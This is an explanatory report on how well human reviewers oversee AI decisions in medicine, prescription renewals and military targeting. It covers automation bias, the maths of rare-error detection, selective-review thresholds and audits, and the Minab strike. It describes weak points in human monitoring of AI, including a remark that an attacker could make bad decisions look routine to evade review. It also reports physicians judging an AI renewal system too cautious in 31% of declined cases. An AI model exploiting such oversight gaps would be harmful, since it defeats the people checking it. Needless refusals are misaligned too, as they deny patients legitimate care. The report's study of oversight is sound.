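Doctors do not seem to be much safer from an AI's mistakes when they can choose whether to look at its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious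 mistakes in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the recommendations contained a planted mistake, the drop on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, which makes the harm look larger than a comparison with no advice would. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allows a comparison with no advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some. Its help raised the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When its leading suggestion was wrong,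 doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

The doctors behind the 38.8% figure had never seen the AI's answer, yet they often made the same mistake, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. Doctors' and AI systems' mistakes in real work are therefore not independent, which matters for the worked case at the start. If the doctor and the AI there were both wrong on six scans in 100 instead of two, even a perfect referee could get only 94 right.

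In a more encouraging cardiology trial, described in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without a language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, such as a finding that was not in the scan report. The cardiologists caught most of them, and their assessments had fewer errors with the model than without it. Fabrications like these are easier to catch than a wrong judgment, because the doctor can check the report for the finding.

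### Overrides that were right, and overrides that were not

A widely circulated claim in favour of human reviewers appears in the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. It reports that radiologists disagreed with an AI tool on roughly one in fifty of more than 32,000 scans, and that the radiologists were correct in almost 90% of those disagreements.

A study at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, covered 32,501 chest scans of patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Software made by Aidoc marked each scan as showing a clot or not, and a radiologist wrote a report after seeing the result. Expert radiologists then re-read every scan on which the two disagreed. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the software and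 the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans, that the experts sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of the disagreements, and that the software missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

The claim is therefore accurate, but earlier figures from the same scans are less favorable to the radiologists. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported on the researchers' conference talk in December 2024. At that point, the radiologist had been right in 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%, and the AI in 163. In both sets of figures, the radiologists corrected far more mistakes than they introduced and did better than the worked case would suggest.

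Still, the study makes the radiologists look more accurate than a full test would. The experts re-read only the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, so a clot that both missed counts as a correct reading. Iversen reports that radiologists working with the software found 99.2% of clots, but that figure leaves out any clot that both missed. The study also cannot show how many of the radiologists' correct readings depended on the software, because they had seen its output first.

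*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* found nearly the opposite elsewhere. Researchers ran a clot-detecting AI over scans from 3,316 patients that radiologists had already reported on. Of the 717 patients with a clot, the radiologists had missed 60 and the AI missed 23. The AI was right in roughly 70 of the 95 disagreements. Most of the clots the radiologists missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries, but a hospital with these radiologists and this software would have had little reason to prefer the human reading by default. The value of an override depends on the system and the people involved, so an organisation can't assume that Northwell's figure applies to it.

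In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, New York judges deciding bail seemed to predict less well than an algorithm, so they might also be poor at correcting one. In-Mind cites research on risk assessment in which people introduced errors into output that had been accurate or fair.

A judge's overrides may be less reliable than a radiologist's for two reasons. The Northwell radiologists were better than the software at finding clots, and the answer was in the image in front of them, whereas a judge has to predict what a defendant will do from facts that may have little to do with it. The radiologists could also learn from their mistakes, because the hospital had experts review the disagreements and correct the patient's report. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court.

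### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, in which people either act on a wrong prompt or fail to act when the system gives no prompt, is the most studied explanation. Researchers first described it among pilots, and it occurs in routine medical practice as well as in trials. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the patients received unnecessary drugs. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to check, and non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong outputs more often than specialists do.

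Accepting the AI's answer is often reasonable. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time, and will take less time than one who checks each case. Approving everything does harm only in the other 2% of cases, but the organisation employs the reviewer to catch those errors.

Reviewers' attention also fades. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* suggests that a radiologist with a very accurate AI will drift from judging the image to confirming the AI's answer after the hundredth scan. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to catch the mistake in front of them.

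Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues may have seen something like this drift in practice. They followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system over 117,063 lung scans. When the AI reported a clot, the radiologists rejected its finding 30% of the time in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers leave both explanations open, and rejection rates alone are not enough to choose between them. Patients' death rates did not noticeably change, which is reassuring, but a small number of extra mistakes would not show up in those rates.

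The same study shows why an override rate is a poor measure of attention. The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over an alert to look at it. Radiologists who looked at 8% of alerts and those who looked at 45% both agreed with the AI's clot findings 81% of the time. Their override rates were the same, even though the first group seems to have disagreed by passing over alerts and the second by examining them.

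Anchoring is related to automation bias but starts earlier. A first answer from any source pulls later estimates towards it, so a doctor who has read "pneumonia" on the screen tends to look for signs of pneumonia. Checking more carefully does not always correct this, because she may examine the patient thoroughly and still ask the wrong questions.

Reviewers may lose skill over years of checking an AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and asks when she would stop noticing missing clauses, a skill that comes from drafting contracts herself. The argument is plausible, since people learn most skills by practising them, but the article supports it with reasoning rather than measurements. If it is right, an organisation that tests its reviewers in the first month and finds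 that they catch most mistakes could be relying on an outdated result three years later.

### Rare errors and ignored alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer checks a system's decisions. The detection rate is the share of bad decisions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of good decisions that the reviewer stops. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who stops every decision has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

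Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, five of which are wrong. A human reviewer catches 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. She therefore catches three of the five errors, but also flags about ten of the 995 correct decisions. Only three of the about 13 decisions she flags are wrong.

In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

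share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The reviewer in the following table is equally skilled in every row. Only the AI's error rate changes.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Caught | Good decisions stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 6% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer's objections become less likely to be right. Colleagues who look into them will usually find nothing wrong, so even conscientious colleagues may stop looking. A conscientious reviewer will also notice that her doubts are rarely confirmed and raise fewer of them, which lowers the detection rate as well as the false alarm rate.

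If the reviewer's word is final, the organisation ends up with 12 wrong decisions per 1,000 (two errors she missed and ten correct decisions she wrongly stopped), up from five without her. She is still worth having if a bad decision does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one. That is very likely true of a missed bleed, but much less clear for a delayed refund. A second person could remove most of the false alarms by quickly checking the 13 flagged cases, provided that person takes the flags seriously.

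The 60% in this example may be too high. In Dratsch's study, radiologists who were given a wrong suggestion still chose the right rating between 20% and 46% of the time. Nearly a third of the suggestions in that study's main set were wrong, as were half of those in the Pakistani trial. A reviewer who sees one mistake a month has much less reason to stay suspicious than one who sees a mistake every few cases, so detection rates from trials like these probably overstate what an organisation would get from the same people at work.

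### Which designs help

The most common suggestion is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't anchor them. Everett and colleagues tested this by having some doctors answer first and others read the AI's analysis first. Doctors who answered first scored 82% overall and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, which is not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. But the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The researchers planted no mistakes in the advice, and the model was better than the doctors, so anything that made the doctors follow it would have raised their scores.

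The trial did find that the model anchored on the doctor's diagnoses when it saw them first, so its second opinion was only partly independent. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it had seen them before giving its own, and in 3% when it had not. An organisation that wants two independent judgments has to record both before either the human or the model sees the other's.

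Recording the reviewer's judgment first also leaves a list of real disagreements, whether or not it improves accuracy. If someone later establishes who was right, the organisation can calculate how often its reviewers' overrides are correct. Without this record, it can't tell whether a reviewer agrees with the AI or has stopped checking its decisions.

The best direct evidence is for warnings about particular outputs, although it comes from a single trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate mistakes. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation that combined the ratings of three other language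 models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because a planted mistake may be easier for another model to spot than one that all language models tend to make. The result also may not apply to mistakes that an attacker has designed to pass such checks.

The evidence that explanations help reviewers is much weaker than their popularity suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. In their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with worse results unless people also got feedback. A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

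Feedback looks promising, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Having experts review disagreements, as Northwell does, is a practical way to provide it where the correct answer becomes known soon enough. Training is harder to judge. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice still affected doctors who had taken a 20-hour course, but every doctor had taken it, so it may have helped somewhat. *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without the AI, by analogy with pilots. This is a sensible precaution against loss of skill, but the article cites no trial of it.

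An organisation that already has a reviewer may learn more from its own trial than from any of these results. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Michelle Vaccaro said that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work. The article recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, the AI alone and both together. A hospital could do this on past scans with known outcomes, without putting patients at risk.

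In nearly all of these designs, the AI makes a complete decision and a person then checks it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that results would be better if the person and the AI each did only the parts of the work at which they are clearly stronger. Only three of their 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance. Those three showed an average gain (g = 0.22), but the interval, −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to rule out a loss. One way to divide the work is to send people only the cases in which the AI's confidence is low.

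## Can human review be kept for the cases that need it?

A reviewer who checks every case spends most of her time on cases that the system got right. Selective review is an arrangement in which only some decisions, usually the doubtful ones, go to a person. The system handles the rest with the human out of the loop. For head scans, it could work like this:

1. The system scores each scan with its estimate of the probability of a bleed.
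2. Two thresholds sort the scores. Below the lower one, the system clears the scan by itself. Between the two, it refers the scan to a doctor. Above the upper one, it raises the alarm without waiting for her.
3. The doctor decides the scans that the system referred.

A hospital can also do without the upper threshold, so that a doctor sees every scan the system does not clear.

### Where to set the thresholds

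The expected loss of a decision is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. The system should refer a case when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review.

The cost of review includes the doctor's time and any harm that the wait does to the patient.

Suppose again that a missed bleed counts as a loss of 100 and a needless flag as a loss of 1. The doctor misses 10% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of clean scans, and each review adds a loss of 0.1. If a scan has a 2% chance of a bleed, clearing it has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Referring it to the doctor has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.10 × 100 for a possible miss, plus 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 for a possible false alarm, plus 0.1 for the review, or about 0.35. This is the lowest of the three, so the system should refer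 the scan.

| Chance of a bleed | Loss if machine clears | Loss if machine flags | Loss if doctor decides, with review cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | Clear |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.35 | Refer |
| 30% | 30.00 | 0.70 | 3.14 | Flag |

With these numbers, scans are worth referring when the chance of a bleed is between about 0.17% and 7.8%, far below even odds. At 30%, a doctor who misses one bleed in ten does more harm by overruling correct alarms than good by cancelling false ones. If each review cost 0.5 instead of 0.1, the range would shrink to between 0.6% and 4.1%.

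The rule depends on two things that a hospital has to check. The scores must be calibrated, so that, for example, about two in every 100 scans with a score of 2% show a bleed. The doctor's error rates must also be measured on the kind of scan she will receive. Doctors and AI systems often make the same mistakes, so her average accuracy probably overstates her accuracy on scans that are hard for the AI.

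### Breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening is the best-tested example. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Two large studies have tested using AI to direct radiologists' effort.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

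*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study at 12 screening sites in Germany. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use software made by Vara, which employed some of the paper's authors. The software used one threshold to tag more than half of the examinations as normal and another to pick out the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious examinations to be normal, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists still read every examination.

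The table combines these papers with trial-arm sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and recall rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which cover the first 80,033 women in MASAI. In each pair, the result with AI support comes first.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
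|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 / 52,872 | 260,739 / 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 / 5.0 | 6.7 / 5.7 |
| Women recalled for tests, per 1,000 | 22 / 20 | 37.4 / 38.3 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 / 1.76 | Not measured |
| Reading workload with AI | 44% lower | Not compared |
| Radiologists reading low-scoring examinations | One | Two |

A screening programme can find more cancers by finding harmless ones, so the rate of interval cancers also matters. These are cancers that appear between screenings, either because screening missed them or because they grew afterwards. In MASAI the rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though it narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening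 caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Because MASAI assigned women at random, it is good evidence that the whole arrangement caused the extra detections. It can't show how much of the increase came from choosing one reader or two and how much came from the help with detection. Since a radiologist read every examination, the trial supports dropping only the second reader for low-scoring examinations, which is a much smaller step than dropping both.

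PRAIM covered more sites and makes of equipment, but its comparison is weaker. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the others, so the group without AI had more cancers to find. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The 17.6% increase behind the table's figures appeared only after the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of cancer that might never have harmed some of the women. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

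Selective review could cut reading by 56.7%, according to PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the trial's results as if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. They found that the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls, though no radiologist actually worked this way. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged as normal, and screening would have missed all 45 if nobody had read them.

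### Medical decisions that no clinician approves

Software already screens patients for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the photographs first. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either sends the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

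The FDA limited the software to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it gives no result if the photographs are poor. The FDA reports that in a trial with 900 patients, the software caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without. Roughly one patient in eight with more than mild disease would therefore go home with a clear result. The next screening can still catch that patient's disease, but there is no such safeguard for a missed bleed in the brain.

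Utah is testing a less settled case in a pilot, begun in January 2026, in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 permitted drugs, and the original list ranges from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner.

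The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system compares the prescription with a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It sends complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one. Physicians step back in three phases:

- for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy;
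- for the next 1,000, a physician reviews each decision afterwards;
- after that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A human still had to approve each renewal beforehand, so there were no results yet from renewals without prior approval. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information about the other 9%, which went to a second physician. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Neither did for the other 3%, or about two in every 100 requests. Physicians also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, or about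 nine in every 100 requests.

These numbers measure agreement rather than patients' health, and they come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months in, reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

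In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, partly because patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. The agreement rate doesn't rule out these problems, because the physicians judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. If a worsening condition would show only in a physical examination, the reviewer would miss it too.

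The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. Doctronic said in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may improve on current practice, but nobody has compared the two.

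Utah has since approved similar pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions, but only for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI plans to renew prescriptions for about 148 medicines and that the state has added outside evaluators.

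### Where selective review goes wrong

A confidence threshold sends a case to a reviewer only when the system's confidence is low, so even a better reviewer can't catch the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two releases of a mammography model on past examinations. The newer release gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both releases gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The update helped mostly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some of the interval cancers that scored below 10 may not have been visible yet, so those scores were not necessarily mistakes.

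An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making bad decisions look routine.

Mistakes also stay hidden longest among the cases the system clears. Radiologists found the 45 cancers in PRAIM only because they read examinations that the software had tagged as normal. If an organisation stops reading its cleared cases, the selective-labels problem arises again, and its records may make the system look excellent because they leave out the cases where it failed.

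Thresholds can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. Updating the AI can also make a threshold out of date, and Vara changed its models three times during PRAIM. An easy early warning to track is the share of cases the system clears each week. If it jumps from 60% to 70%, someone should find out why, even before anyone knows whether the extra cases were safe to clear.

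The last weak point is that the reviewer knows how the system has sorted the case. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag. This is partly because normal images are quicker to read, but Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias. The same bias could lead radiologists to miss a cancer. A flag, on the other hand, can make a harmless shadow look like a tumour.

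The safety net avoided some of this because it appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. Radiologists then changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other alerts, and the study had not yet established how many of those women had cancer.

Selective review may also make reviewers more alert, because mistakes are less rare among the doubtful cases than among all of them.

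### Auditing the cleared cases

An organisation can check the cases its system cleared by having people review a random sample of them in full. The sample has to be random because an audit of only borderline cases would miss errors the system made with high confidence. Reviewers should not know that the system cleared these cases, so the sample should be mixed into their ordinary work with the scores hidden.

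If she finds *k* bad decisions in a sample of *n*, and her detection rate is *d*, then

estimated bad decisions in the pile = cases cleared × *k* / (*n* × *d*).

Suppose the hospital has cleared 20,000 scans and audits 2,000 of them. The doctor finds nine bleeds. She misses one bleed in ten, so the sample probably contained ten, and all 20,000 scans about 100. With only nine bleeds found, the true total could plausibly be from 45 to 190. She will also wrongly flag about 100 clean scans, so a second doctor has to check every scan she flags.

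The estimated 100 missed bleeds are 0.5% of the cleared scans, about three times the 0.17% threshold for referring a scan to the doctor. Clearing these scans has an average expected loss of 0.5 per scan. Having the doctor read them would reduce that to about 0.2, including the loss from the review itself. The hospital should lower its clearing threshold or recalibrate the scores.

An audit that finds no bad cases limits how common they are likely to be, but doesn't rule them out. If a share *p* of cleared cases are bad and the auditor misses nothing, the probability of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If an audit of 300 cases finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and with 3,000 cases it could be 0.1%. In Utah, if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, with one renewal each,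 the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would be about 0.24%.

Audits are a poor way to measure very rare mistakes. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,800 examinations tagged as normal, so an audit of 1,000 would most likely have found none. Auditors would need to read about 58,000 to expect to find ten. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are a better measure because they can reveal mistakes in any of the examinations tagged as normal, but they take up to two years to appear.

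Reviewing a sample also protects few of the patients outside it. If 3% of Doctronic's renewals were inappropriate, 1,000 renewals would include 30 inappropriate ones, and a 5–10% sample would contain only two or three of those. The other patients with inappropriate renewals would already have their pills, in some cases a 90-day supply.

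## How much control do people have over AI-assisted decisions to use force?

Armed forces use AI to plan attacks and to carry them out. Planning software can suggest which buildings or vehicles to strike, and some weapons can pick their own target after launch. Public debate is mostly about these weapons, but the gravest recent mistake linked to military AI began in planning, and people made the final decision to strike.

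### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a Bloomberg investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* gives their account:

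1. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The main US intelligence database listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.
2. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018, which anyone could buy, showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019, US analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database. The main record stayed as it was.
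4. In late February 2026, the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
5. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound.

Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejects their report. If the experts are right, the mistake was in identifying the building, and better missile guidance would not have prevented it.

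The Pentagon used AI in the war on Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images and other intelligence and lets staff plan a strike in a single program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons.

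People disagree about how far the software was to blame. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true, and nobody was checking the records if staff relied on the software to do it while the company thought it was the military's job. Gaube and colleagues found the same danger in their hiring example, where each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other.

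The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The people who approved the strike therefore had the power to stop it, but they apparently lacked correct information about the site, and perhaps the time to look for it.

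None of this shows whether AI made such mistakes more or less common. At least one of more than 1,000 targets was wrong, but nobody has published a count of any others or an estimate of how many errors slower planning would have produced. Planners were also making mistakes because of old records long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its previous address.

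### What another check would have caught

A slower review would have helped only if the reviewer had used the extra time to look at new information. Semafor points out that someone working only from old records and images would have seen nothing to suggest that the site was no longer military.

| Check | What it would have shown at Minab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the same record more carefully | A Revolutionary Guard facility | Repeats the record's mistake |
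| Comparing new satellite images with old ones | New walls, entrances and a football pitch | Needs recent images and a trained analyst |
| Searching other intelligence databases | The analysts' remarks from 2019 | Finds only what someone has recorded |
| Searching public maps and websites | Years of online activity by a school | Entries may be out of date or planted by an enemy |

Any of the last three would probably have raised a doubt. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had its own website. Michael Page of Human Rights Watch told TIME (2026) that a decade of changes at the compound should have clearly signalled that it was a place to avoid. It is less certain which satellite images the planners used. NDTV cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old and did not show the school.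 That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, unless the planners' images were older than reported or nobody recognised the school in them.

Checking every target would have been manageable. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Analysts could have done much of that work for fixed buildings before the war began. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the rush and cuts to civilian-protection staff. The team responsible for limiting civilian harm reportedly did not review the target.

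An automatic cross-check could reduce the work further. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have suggested having software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are misclassified, and that the check catches four of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Analysts would then examine about 54 targets, which would take 27 hours instead of 500. Only four of the 54 flags would be right, so the analysts would have to keep taking each flag seriously after dozens of false alarms.

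The military seems to have moved in this direction. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir has built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. How much this helps depends on where the new tools get their data. A second program using the same wrong record would also identify the school as a valid target. In Belgrade, comparing US databases would not have reliably caught the error, because several of them had the old address.

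### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The planners at Minab could in principle have waited, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide. The Patriot is an American system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, which means the system fires unless the operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode the operator has to give the order, but the computer still identifies the object.

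During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired because they thought they were under attack. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked its own communications link to headquarters. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

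In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This approach may suit a war in which an enemy fires many missiles, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false.

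The task force wanted more operator involvement, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was already involved and had little besides the computer's classification to go on. An operator can correct a mistaken identification only with information from another source, such as a working link to a headquarters that knows which friendly aircraft are in the area. Holding fire to wait for confirmation also carries a risk, because the crew might have died if the object had really been an anti-radiation missile.

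### The case for less human control

Speed is the strongest reason to let a weapon act by itself. An anti-ship missile can appear over the horizon too late for a ship's crew to discuss it. British policy has accepted this argument since 2022. The Ministry of Defence says that it will not field weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but this does not have to mean a person approving each shot. The ministry argues in its policy paper that live supervision could needlessly limit a defensive system, such as one protecting a ship from hypersonic missiles. People would instead set the system's limits beforehand, when they design it and decide where to switch it on.

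The US military is considering a similar move for targeting in general. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. A new chapter contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that fast warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

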